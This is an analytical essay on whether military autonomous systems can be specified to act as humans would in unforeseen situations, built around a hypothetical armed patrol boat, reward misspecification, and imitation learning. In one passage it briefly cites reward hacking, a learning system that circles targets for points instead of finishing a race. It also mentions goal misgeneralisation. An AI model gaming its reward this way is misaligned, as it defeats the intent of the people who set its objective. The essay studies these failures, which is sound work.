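# Specifying Military Autonomous Systems to Act as Humans Would in Unforeseen Situations, and the Limits of Doing So

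## What it means to specify a machine to act as a human would

A military autonomous system is a machine that, once someone has activated it, chooses some of its own actions without further human input. Armed forces have used such machines for decades. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that in the 1980s the United States fielded the Patriot missile system and a shipborne gun, both able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person. Those weapons do a narrow job against a narrow class of objects, but planners are now considering systems with broader uses. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon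 Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, although a Pentagon official insisted that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions.

The wider a machine's job, the more often it will meet situations that nobody planned for. Commanders then want it to do what a competent person would have done in its place. That standard is easy to state, but it is much harder to say what it means and whether anyone can build it into a machine beforehand.

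### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is the armed case. In its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense defines it as a weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can pick out targets and attack them with no further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and the weapon applies force when the readings fit a stored "target profile". The person who switched it on therefore cannot know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. On the ICRC's definition a landmine is an autonomous weapon, while a drone that only navigates by itself is not. (The Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive.)

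Government experts in Geneva did not settle on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems until September 2026. Their wording covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that people may therefore be unable to tell in advance which parts of a network of sensors and weapons make up the autonomous weapon. In November, states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported.

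Horowitz and Kahn prefer to treat a weapon's autonomy as a matter of degree, measured by its discretion in selecting and engaging targets. Discretion is the useful notion here. A mine, for example, has almost none, and nobody expects it to act as a person would.

### A patrol boat in a strait

Imagine an uncrewed armed patrol boat guarding a strait in wartime. Enemy jamming interrupts its radio link to shore. One morning its cameras pick up a fishing vessel towing a disabled enemy launch, a small naval craft with a gun on the bow. People on both decks are waving.

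The boat's designers had provided for a good deal:

- Enemy launches. The boat carries a target profile for them and may fire on a match inside its patrol zone.
- Fishing vessels. The boat may not fire on them. It warns them off and logs their position.
- Distress. If a vessel sends a standard radio distress call, the boat relays it to shore.
- A lost link. The boat goes on patrolling under its last orders.

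They had not provided for two vessels joined by a rope, for an enemy craft that cannot move, or for people waving. The rule for launches permits fire and the rule for fishing vessels forbids it, but a shell meant for one could hit the other. Nobody has sent a radio call, so the distress rule does not apply. The waving might mean surrender, a plea for help, a warning of mines ahead, or a trick to draw the boat in.

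The law of war makes the case harder for a machine that works from profiles. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as warships, from objects that become targets through their use, and gives the example of a civilian bus that carried troops but returned to civilian work before the strike. The launch belongs with the warships. The fishing vessel may have become a target through its use, if its skipper is working for the enemy navy, or he may only have stopped to help men in trouble. The launch's crew are legally protected if they are wounded or surrendering, but a machine cannot tell either from a hull shape or radar signature.

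The boat's specification is everything that people fixed before it left harbour: the rules above, the training data from which its software learned what a launch looks like, the limits on where and how long it may operate, and its objective. Engineers often write the objective as an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes, and the system tries to maximise the score. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook view, the "right thing" for a machine to do is whatever the objective supplied to it defines as right. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) quotes this view and criticises it, arguing that the phrase "right thing" is likely to confuse discussions of law and ethics. A toy example supports this concern.

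Suppose the designers award 10 points for each enemy craft destroyed, take away 1,000 for each civilian vessel hit, and take away 1 for each hour off the patrol line. Let *p* be the probability that a shot which destroys the launch also hits the fishing vessel. The expected scores are then:

- fire on the launch: 10 − 1,000*p*
- carry on patrolling: 0
- escort both vessels to harbour, six hours away: −6

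The boat fires if *p* is below 1 per cent and otherwise sails on. It never helps the people waving, whatever they mean by it, because the formula has no term for people who have stopped fighting. The designers could add one to fix this case now that someone has thought of it.

Human judgement is a person's decision about what matters and what to do in a particular case, including one that no rule covers. The US directive requires "appropriate levels" of it over the use of force. An officer on the bridge could use the points table and still see that its author had forgotten about surrender. A much older kind of weapon lacks this ability. Horowitz, interviewed by Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, described a missile that, with no human supervision after launch, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, even if the radar is on the roof of a school or a hospital.

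### Which human, and what about her?

If the standard is one particular officer, a captain with long service in the strait, then "act as she would" has at least three readings, which lead to three different actions in the case of the tow.

If acting as a human would means copying her, the machine should do what she would actually do. Two years ago a boat that seemed to be in distress exploded beside her ship. She has since fired warning shots at anyone who waves her closer, so a machine that copies her faithfully would fire them too.

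On the values reading, the machine should serve what she cares about. She believes sailors help people who cannot save themselves, and she regrets how jumpy she has become. Her warning shots also protect a crew. The patrol boat has no crew, so the same values favour approaching slowly and offering help.

On the authority reading, the machine should stay within what her superiors have allowed her to do. Her orders let her stop vessels in the zone and fire on those she has positively identified as hostile, but she needs permission from shore to leave the patrol line or take prisoners. If the machine follows these orders and has not positively identified the two vessels as hostile, it holds fire, tracks them and reports when the link comes back.

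These readings also require different information from the designers. For a machine to copy her decisions, they need records of those decisions. For it to serve her values, they need an account of what she values and how she would trade one value against another, which she may never have worked out herself. For it to act within her authority, they need a list of permissions, which is easier to get because armed forces already write permissions down. *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*, a 2026 opinion column in The Blaze, proposes governing autonomous weapons by the three weapons control statuses that air defenders use, which a commander sets to suit the place. "Weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, "weapons tight" only at targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything not positively identified as friendly.

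The proposal has merit because it leaves the judgement to a commander who knows the area. But a weapons status permits actions without choosing among them. Under weapons tight, for example, the boat may hold fire and either wait or help. The proposal also depends on the commander having correctly anticipated conditions in the area. The column's example of an easy setting is the Taiwan Strait in a declared conflict, where civilian traffic is minimal and telling targets apart is "nearly trivial". That may be right most of the time, but the tow is an exception, and under weapons free the fishing vessel is a permitted target unless another rule protects it.

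My sense of what most commanders would want cannot settle which reading is right, but the readings combine naturally. Authority limits what the machine may do, and values guide its choice within those limits. Copying human decisions is tempting mainly because decisions are easier to record than values.

### Unforeseen, unforeseeable, rare and new

An unforeseen situation is one that the people who specified and tested the system did not consider, whether or not they could have. It is also unforeseeable if nobody could have considered it with the knowledge available at the time. The tow is unforeseen but foreseeable, because boats break down and other boats tow them, and the designers would have learned of the case by spending an afternoon with the local fishing fleet.

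The case becomes unforeseeable if, the night before, the two sides' local commanders agreed a truce by radio under which crews who wish to surrender will have a fishing vessel tow them in and will wave as they approach. This signal did not exist when the designers finished their work, but they could have foreseen that some new signal of surrender might appear. Whether an event is foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Designers who cannot list the particular signal can still provide for the general possibility, for instance by having the boat hold fire at any disabled craft.

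The difference matters legally. The ICRC holds that users of an autonomous weapon must account for all "reasonably foreseeable" changes in circumstances between activation and strike. On that view, a commander who failed to think of a tow has no excuse, while one surprised by last night's truce may have one. But the Department of Defense, whose concern is engineering, counts "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of system failure, along with software errors and jamming, and makes no exception for situations that nobody could have anticipated.

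A rare event differs from an event of a new kind because it belongs to a category the designers already have. Suppose one encounter in a thousand involves a launch with a dead engine. If encounters are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in 3,000 recorded encounters is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, so a larger data set or a simulator will supply examples. An event of a new kind fits none of the categories. More recordings of the old kinds do not help with it, and software that must assign every encounter to a known category will assign this one wrongly, perhaps with high confidence. The tow is difficult for software because its parts are all familiar. Software that examines one vessel at a time will correctly identify a launch and a fishing vessel but miss the important fact that one is towing the other.

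### Why soldiers can go on when their orders run out

Armies faced this problem long before they had computers, since subordinates also run into situations that their orders do not cover. One answer is commander's intent, a statement of purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The Modern War Institute at West Point reduces it to what must be done and why, such as taking a hill to provide cover for the unit below. A sergeant who knows the reason can tell that taking the hill no longer serves its purpose if the unit has already moved. *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* recounts that Admiral Nelson similarly prepared his captains before Trafalgar. He expected communications to degrade in the battle, so he built a shared understanding of his objectives and gave his captains simple principles to act on.

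For the patrol boat, the intent might be: "Keep the strait open to merchant ships, so that the port does not run short of food." A young officer with those words and no radio could work out much of what to do. She would notice that her orders did not fit a vessel under tow. She would infer from the purpose that a launch without an engine threatens no merchant ship, and that sinking a fishing crew would not help supply the port. She would then check her plan against the law and her rules of engagement, and be accountable for it afterwards.

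Most of what she relies on here is not in the sentence. Nobody told her that drowning men matter, or that her commander would be appalled to read that she had shelled them. The same institute warns against "dueling priorities", such as taking the hill and losing no soldiers, and recommends ranking priorities in a strict hierarchy. That is sound advice for a commander addressing people, because they fill in the rest without being asked. A machine that applied the hierarchy literally, always putting the open strait first, might sink the launch on the slight chance that someone repairs its engine. A language model can also read the sentence and may well propose something sensible, but we need evidence to know whether it would remain competent in situations unlike its training data.

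People do not apply intent as reliably as the doctrine suggests. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, wrote in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* that no other organisation works as hard as the US Army at making intent explicit. Yet *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* reports a simulation in which subordinate commanders matched their senior commander's intent in only 34 per cent of situations. Some of the mismatched decisions may have been better than what the senior commander intended. The figure is still a problem for anyone who wants a machine to act "as a human would", because it suggests that competent officers with the same training and orders often disagree about what to do.

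### The argument for bounding such machines

The case against relying on an autonomous system in unforeseen situations has five premises:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the situations that the system will meet, so written rules and objectives will leave some uncovered.
2. Judgement that a system learns from human decisions does not reliably extend to situations unlike those it learned from.
3. Opponents look for the uncovered situations and bring them about on purpose.
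4. Autonomous systems that respond to one another create further situations that no one specified.
5. In such situations humans would do better.

The proposed conclusion is that people should bound these systems rather than trust them to improvise. A bounded system may act by itself only within an operating envelope of stated places, times, targets and conditions.

Premises 1 and 2 cover the two ways of specifying a machine, by writing rules and by learning. The argument needs both premises, because gaps in the rules would matter much less if learned judgement carried over to new situations. Premises 3 and 4 are about how often the gaps matter. A boat that freezes when it detects a tow rope might be an acceptable risk if it met one tow in ten years, but the risk is greater if an enemy has discovered the flaw.

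The argument depends heavily on premise 5, and the evidence for it is mixed. Its defenders cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false, but Shattuck's result counts somewhat against it. The premise also compares machines with people, so showing that machines fail in new situations does not establish it, because tired and frightened people fail in them too.

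Even if we grant all five premises, the conclusion needs one more step, because an envelope is itself a specification written in advance and premise 1 applies to it too. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining limits on the weapon's targets, duration and area with control of the surroundings (keeping civilians out, for example) and human supervision. Such limits are attractive because a short list of what the machine may do, with everything else forbidden, is easier to get right than a complete list of what it should do. That holds only where doing nothing is tolerable. The Department of Defense states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", and a patrol boat that stops and waits for instructions may leave the people on the launch to drown.

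## Why written rules and objectives leave cases uncovered

The patrol boat's designers had not thought of a tow. A longer list of rules would have fixed this particular case, but logicians, philosophers, lawyers and economists have all found reasons to expect that even careful people with plenty of time will leave gaps.

### Conditions that nobody writes down

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, noticed that a rule such as "to cross the river, take the rowboat" needs an endless list of conditions. The boat must have oars and rowlocks, neither may be broken, and they must fit each other. McCarthy called this the qualification problem, and it also affects the patrol boat's rules. "Escort a vessel in distress to harbour" is a good rule only if the harbour is open, under friendly control, deep enough and free of mines.

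McCarthy (1996), in a web edition of work he drafted in 1979, proposed a remedy called circumscription. The program tentatively assumes that it has all the relevant facts, and that nothing exists in the situation beyond what those facts imply. If its facts don't imply a leak, it treats the boat as sound. It can act on that conclusion at once, or first look for facts that would change the plan.

People reason this way constantly, and a machine that did not could never begin a mission. But the conjecture can be wrong when the program lacks a relevant fact. Software with no concept of a tow rope will treat the launch and the fishing vessel as unconnected, even when one is towing the other.

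### Words with open edges

If the designers add a rule against firing on anyone who is surrendering, they depend on the word "surrendering". However carefully we define such a word, a case may turn up that the definition does not settle, because nobody had needed to decide it before. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this feature "open texture" in the 1940s. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but people can reasonably disagree about a bicycle or a toy car.

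A crew standing with raised hands beside an abandoned gun is plainly surrendering, but it is unclear whether a crew waving from a boat under tow, with its gun still loaded, is surrendering too. The designers could stipulate, for instance, that every disabled craft counts as surrendering. That condition is precise, but it protects a crew that is repairing its gun and fails to protect one that surrenders with a working engine.

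The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who has studied how people interact with machines for decades, searched the law of war for a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), Suchman told government experts in Geneva that there is none. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

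### Deciding beforehand or on the spot

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, because the lawmaker decides in advance how fast is too fast. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, which leaves that decision to the driver and perhaps later to a court. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they go wrong in cases the lawmaker did not consider. Standards can fit such cases if someone competent applies them.

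Much of the law of war consists of standards. For example, it forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. If a machine can act only on written conditions, somebody has to replace that standard with a rule.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013), Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, suggests that people set a conservative ceiling on civilian harm for each kind of target, such as a tank. Operators would adjust the ceiling to the area and the phase of the war, and the software could raise it if the tank is part of a larger concentration or is heading for the front. The program also needs a number for the level of doubt at which it holds fire, whereas the legal test is whether a reasonable attacker would hesitate. Schmitt grants that the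 number is difficult to choose, because more doubt is tolerable on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area.

I think this conversion could work for familiar cases, but it adjusts only for considerations that somebody thought of beforehand. An officer who asks whether the harm would be excessive can consider that the launch cannot move, but a numerical ceiling for launches will ignore that fact unless someone has included mobility as a variable.

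### Incomplete contracts

Economists know the same difficulty from employment and trade. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world, and nobody writes such contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare them with reward functions, the formulas that score a learning system's actions. They find that the two have gaps for much the same reasons:

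- People fail to think of a circumstance.
- They think of it but judge that working out the terms would cost too much.
- They cannot state the term in a usable form. A court may be unable to verify it, or engineers may not know how to make a machine learn it.
- They leave the matter open on purpose, expecting to know more later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points scored in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race.

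Incomplete contracts between people usually work because law, custom and conscience supply what lawyers call implied terms. A worker paid a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even though her contract does not mention vases. A robot given only the written terms would knock the vase over.

A rule about vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients need at once, perhaps the worker should let the vase break, and an instruction to disturb as little as possible fails. If the patients believe that breaking this vase will anger the gods, perhaps she should keep it from breaking. Like the worker, the young officer who works out what to do from one sentence of commander's intent relies on implied terms.

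### One missing term

Even when the arithmetic is right, a gap in the objective can reverse a decision. Suppose a second design team gives the patrol boat a simpler objective than the one described earlier. Stopping the enemy launch is worth 100 points and losing the patrol boat costs 40. If the boat fires on the launch under tow, it stops the launch with probability 0.9 and is lost with probability 0.1. If it waits, the launch's crew may repair their engine, and the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.2. The expected scores are:

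- fire: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 = 86
- wait: 0.6 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 52

The boat fires. Now add the four civilians on the fishing vessel, who are certain to die if it fires and safe if it waits, and count each death as a loss of 50:

- fire: 86 − 4 × 50 = −114
- wait: 52

With the missing term added, the boat waits. Without it, firing scored only 34 points more than waiting, so a chance of just over 17 per cent of killing all four is enough to make the boat wait.

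Better equipment would not have exposed the mistake. If an improved gun and better armour made firing certain to succeed, the original score for firing would rise from 86 to 100, and the scores would favour the wrong action by a wider margin. Including civilian deaths in the score is not enough either, unless they are given enough weight. If each life counts for 8 points, the boat still fires, by 54 to 52, while at 9 points it waits. Getting commanders to state such weights is a separate task.

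The omission may also be in how an objective is measured. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a system whose designers want to reduce the enemy's presence and measure that presence by the amount of gunfire detected. The system attacks building sites and firework displays because they are loud. This hypothetical case shows how such a failure could happen, but not how often it would.

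Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield relay economists' advice that when one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not, it can be better to limit the reward for the measurable part. Schools that pay teachers by test scores get more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests miss. It is easy to count sunk launches but hard to measure the safety of a fishing fleet, so the designers might do better to value sinking a launch at less than its true military worth.

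### How much harm an omission can do

So far the missing term has led to one bad decision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examine what happens when a machine keeps optimising an incomplete objective. A example with two quantities shows the mechanism. Let *x* be the security of the shipping lane and *y* the safety of the fishing fleet. Both depend on the boat's time and on room in the strait, so improving one eventually worsens the other. We can write this limit as *x* + *y* ≤ 0, where zero for each marks an even split. People care more about each good as it becomes scarcer, so we use the utility function *U* = −e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*). The designers tell the boat only to increase *x*.

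| Lane security *x* | Fleet safety *y* | Utility *U* |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

The first step makes people better off because the lane was too dangerous, so everyone might conclude from a short trial that the objective is sound. After that, each further gain in *x* does more harm than good, and nothing in the boat's objective makes it stop.

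The general theorem concerns a person who values *L* features of the world and a machine whose objective includes fewer than *L* of them. It assumes that:

- the person's utility is continuous and rises with every feature;
- the machine's objective is continuous and rises with every feature that it includes;
- a continuous constraint, which tightens as any feature increases, limits what is possible;
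- the machine pushes its objective towards the highest attainable value.

The result depends mainly on one further condition, that for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set (here, one that is closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and some omitted feature can fall far enough, the machine will eventually reduce the person's utility to or below any given level, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without compactness, harm is no longer guaranteed.

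Whether "without limit" applies therefore depends on how far the omitted feature can fall. A patrol boat can kill only the people it can reach, and it runs out of fuel and ammunition. The theorem also requires a constraint that makes the two goods compete, and they would not compete in that way if guarding the lane also protected the fishermen. The result does not show that every incomplete specification does harm, but I read it as a strong warning against leaving a fixed objective to run for a long time.

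The same paper examines two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold every feature the objective omits at its present level. Each gain in a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain to the person, but the machine must avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed. The second is for a person to revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the objective covers the features that currently matter most for the resources they use, if the machine gives up other things only when doing so serves its objective, and if it changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. But nobody can revise an autonomous boat's objective when jamming has cut its link to shore, which is when the boat is most useful.

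### Does computability theory set a limit?

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a situation in which one of two choices is clearly right, all the information is available and nothing happens by chance, yet no algorithm can always find the right choice. An engineer suspected of sabotage delivers control software for a railway switch, with its source code. A robot guard must detain her if any input would make the software send a train towards workers on the track, and release her otherwise.

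The argument rests on the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a program *H* could do this, we could write a program *D* that takes another program's text, uses *H* to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, *D* would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

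It does not help the guard if the engineer truthfully promises that her software always finishes quickly, in a number of steps proportional to the length of its input. For any program *B* and input *y*, she can write switch software that, on receiving an input of *n* bits, simulates the first *n* steps of *B* on *y* and endangers the workers only if *B* stops within those steps. This software always finishes quickly, but a dangerous input exists exactly if *B* eventually stops. A guard who could always judge the engineer correctly could therefore also solve the halting problem.

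The proof is sound, but it applies less directly to real machines than it may seem. It covers inputs of any length, whereas a real controller has finite memory. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* different states. If it runs on a fixed input for more steps than that without stopping, it has repeated a state and will loop forever, so one can in principle always determine whether the program will stop. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking them all would take far too much computation, though that is a different obstacle from the one in the theorem. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case result, that the hard cases may be rare, and that practical time limits need separate study.

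Armed forces can also avoid many hard cases by refusing software that nobody can verify. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. This is good advice, though such a proof would not show that the specification left out the tow.

They do not address whether a human guard could do better. If a computer could in principle simulate human reasoning, the same limit applies to a person reading the code. If it could not, someone would still have to show that the abilities computers lack help people inspect software. Either way, the theorem gives no reason to prefer a person to a machine. The officer on the bridge in the strait has a different problem, which is to make sense of a few people waving.

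### Recognising when a rule applies

Suchman's main argument is about this difficulty. She observes that military rules always have to be interpreted in a particular situation. A soldier following a rule has to recognise when he is in the circumstances it is meant for. The rule cannot fully specify that ability, and soldiers treat its vagueness as an advantage because it lets one order fit many situations. A machine's designers, by contrast, must state unambiguously which conditions lead to each action. She concludes that a weapon that selects human targets by itself cannot comply with the law of war.

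She draws on a distinction the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, when the United States was planning a computerised defence against nuclear missiles. Software is correct if it does what its specification requires, but it is reliable in use only if the specification also suits the conditions the software meets. The patrol boat could therefore follow every rule and still shell the fishermen. Simulated tests can check correctness, but they cannot guarantee reliability in a real war.

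Schmitt, replying to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, argues that many settings demand much less understanding. He says a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may still lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or operate from a warship on the high seas far from shipping routes, if its users can confine it to such an area and to a suitable period. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has proposed coding the laws of war into machines, likewise expects autonomous weapons to do specialised jobs alongside soldiers.

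The two positions partly overlap. Suchman's argument excludes defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from an uninhabited device, such as an incoming missile. Schmitt accepts that a weapon unable to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets is prohibited where the two are mixed. They disagree about places like the strait, where fishing boats and enemy launches share the water and the weapon has some ability to tell them apart.

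Schmitt's approach handles the tow rather well. A system that cannot satisfactorily identify a person or object as a lawful target must treat it as civilian and count any expected harm to it against the ceiling. The boat therefore counts the fishing vessel's crew as civilians. If the ceiling for a single launch is below four deaths, the boat holds fire, even though it has not interpreted the rope or the waving.

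But suppose the rope breaks and the fishing vessel drifts clear. The launch still matches its target profile, no civilians are near it, and the ceiling on civilian harm no longer prevents an attack. If the men on the launch are surrendering, the autonomous boat needs to recognise it, and the ceiling doesn't help with that. A cautious default covers many situations the designers never imagined, but Suchman's objection still applies to this one.

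### Can language models interpret vague instructions?

The strongest recent reply is that designers no longer need to write everything down. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can take an instruction such as "keep the strait open and treat people decently" and propose a course of action without a definition of "decently". This weakens Suchman's premise that machines need unambiguous conditions for each action. She anticipated part of the reply in 2016, objecting that machine learning still depends on data in specified formats. Models that accept ordinary language and images depend much less on such formats, but they cannot interpret a rope that the boat's cameras did not record.

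Such models also resemble the machines that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed in 2018, which could consult norms outside their reward function, as the worker with the boxes does. The two researchers thought that building a community's norms into a machine would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. People's writing contains a great deal about what they expect of one another, and a model can learn these expectations from it without anyone listing them.

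Still, a sensible answer about the tow would be weak evidence of judgement, because people have written a great deal about towing, surrender and rescue at sea. A harder test, suggested by the story of the vase, is to change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changes when it should. For instance, the launch's gun might be turning to follow the patrol boat, or the fishermen might be towing the launch at gunpoint. The second half of the test is to change only the wording, which should not affect the answer. A model that fails either half is not reliably interpreting the situation, however well it explains itself. Colijn and Podar warn that learning systems may pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar settings, but their scenarios are illustrations and don't show how often a particular model would do so.

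A vague instruction also hands authority to the model. If the commander has not said whether rescuing an enemy crew justifies leaving the patrol line, the model will decide for her, perhaps differently from one encounter to the next. She can add a rule for that case, but the rule will have gaps too. She is relying on what the model learned in training for everything her instructions don't cover.

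## Learning judgement from human decisions

Besides using models trained on text, engineers can train a machine on records of competent people's decisions, so nobody has to define "surrendering" or assign a numerical value to a fisherman's life. How well the machine then judges new situations depends on the training method and on how those situations differ from the recorded ones.

### Copying what people did

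Imitation learning trains a machine to act as an expert acted. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning. A naval officer would patrol the strait while a computer recorded what the sensors showed at each moment and what the officer did next. Engineers would then adjust a model until it gave a high probability to the officer's choice in each recorded situation. On its own patrols, the boat would do whatever the model predicted the officer would do. Engineers call such a rule for choosing actions a policy.

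*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the usual reason for learning from human decisions: the right behaviour is often simple to demonstrate but hard to write as a formula. For example, an officer can steer safely past a trawler without being able to say how close is too close.

Learning from an officer's recorded decisions is difficult because the machine's own actions affect which situations it meets next. If a boat turns slightly late, it comes nearer to the rocks than the officer ever did, and the records don't show what she would do there. The boat has caused a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. A program that misreads one X-ray doesn't cause such a shift, because its mistake has no effect on the next patient.

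### How small errors can grow

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how much damage this can do, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose a patrol has *T* steps and a bad step costs at most 1. In the situations the officer herself gets into, the model disagrees with her at an average rate of *e* per step. Then:

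- Over a whole patrol on the officer's route, the expected number of disagreements is *eT*, so the chance of at least one is no higher than that.
- Until the first disagreement, the boat is exactly where the officer would be and costs nothing extra.
- After it, the boat may be in unfamiliar water, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. That costs at most *T*.

The extra cost is therefore at most *eT* × *T*, or *eT*², so doubling the length of the patrol quadruples the bound. With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the boat has up to a 10 per cent chance of leaving the officer's route, which can add a cost of up to 100, so the expected extra cost can reach 10. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, the figure would be about 5, because later mistakes leave less time for damage. A model that agrees with the officer 99.9 per cent of the time in testing could therefore do much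 worse at sea.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to have the expert label the situations that the machine reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train a first model on the officer's recorded patrols.
2. Let the model steer, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the officer what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data and train again.
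5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the model that performs best in validation.

The bound then becomes *ueT*, where *e* is the error rate in the situations the machine itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the officer takes over straight afterwards. If she can correct any mistake at once, *u* is about 1 and the expected loss is at most 0.1 instead of 10. Ross and colleagues tested the method on steering a car in a racing game and on playing *Super Mario Bros.*, and it beat earlier methods on both.

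The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. An officer can correct a late turn but not a shell that has already been fired. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the patrol, *u* is 100 and the bound returns to 10. The method is therefore more promising for steering a boat than for firing its gun.

With DAgger, the officer can also label only situations that someone has imagined or that a trial has produced. She could probably label one vessel towing another within a minute if it appeared on her screen, but a simulator will never show a tow unless a programmer has thought to include towing.

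### When the squared growth disappears

Foster and colleagues show that the squared growth is less general than researchers had thought. They work with *p*, the chance of any disagreement during a patrol, instead of the error rate per step. By the reasoning above, the extra cost is at most *pT*. They prove that, under certain conditions, *p* depends on the number of patrols the officer recorded and not on their length.

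The shortfall in score is at most 8*R* ln(2*N*/*δ*)/*n*, where *R* is the most a patrol can score, *N* is the number of candidate policies, *n* is the number of recorded patrols, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies, 14,000 recorded patrols and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound is about 1 for a patrol of 100 steps, each worth up to 1. Doubling the number of steps to 200 doubles the bound to about 2, whereas the older bound would quadruple.

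The main conditions are:

- The officer always does the same thing in the same situation.
- One of the candidate policies matches hers exactly.
- The machine learns one policy for the whole patrol, not a separate policy for each step.
- Training scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to her actual choice.

Engineers routinely meet the last two conditions, but human judgement may well break the first two. A captain who is more cautious after a bad night breaks the first, because her choices vary. Foster and colleagues show that when an expert's choices vary, the number of recorded patrols needed can again grow with the square of their length, even if the expert also labels the situations the machine gets into. A captain who relies on the smell of diesel, which the boat's sensors do not record, breaks the second, because no policy available to the machine can match hers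 exactly. The resulting penalty can also grow with the square of the patrol's length, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

In experiments on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow noticeably with the length of the run. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complicated policy. The experts in these tests were themselves neural networks, and the imitators had the same design, so they could in principle represent the experts' policies exactly. The result removes one reason for pessimism about long missions. But the bounds all assume that the environment stays as it was during the recordings, and that assumption fails in a strait where enemy crews have begun to surrender under tow.

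### Inferring what people wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the records differently. The machine infers the objective that best explains the officer's decisions and then works out its own actions from that objective. In outline:

1. Engineers choose the features that an objective may include, such as threats to merchant ships, lives lost and hours off the patrol line.
2. For each possible weighting of those features, the software computes what a competent officer with that objective would have done.
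3. It favours the weightings whose predictions best match the records.
4. At sea, the boat plans for the inferred objective, including in situations where nobody recorded a decision.

An objective may carry over to new situations where habits do not. If the records suggest that officers put saving lives above almost everything else, the boat could hold its fire at the tow even if it had never encountered one. Foster and colleagues also note research showing that this approach can slow the growth of errors when the learner has an accurate model of how its environment responds or can practise in it.

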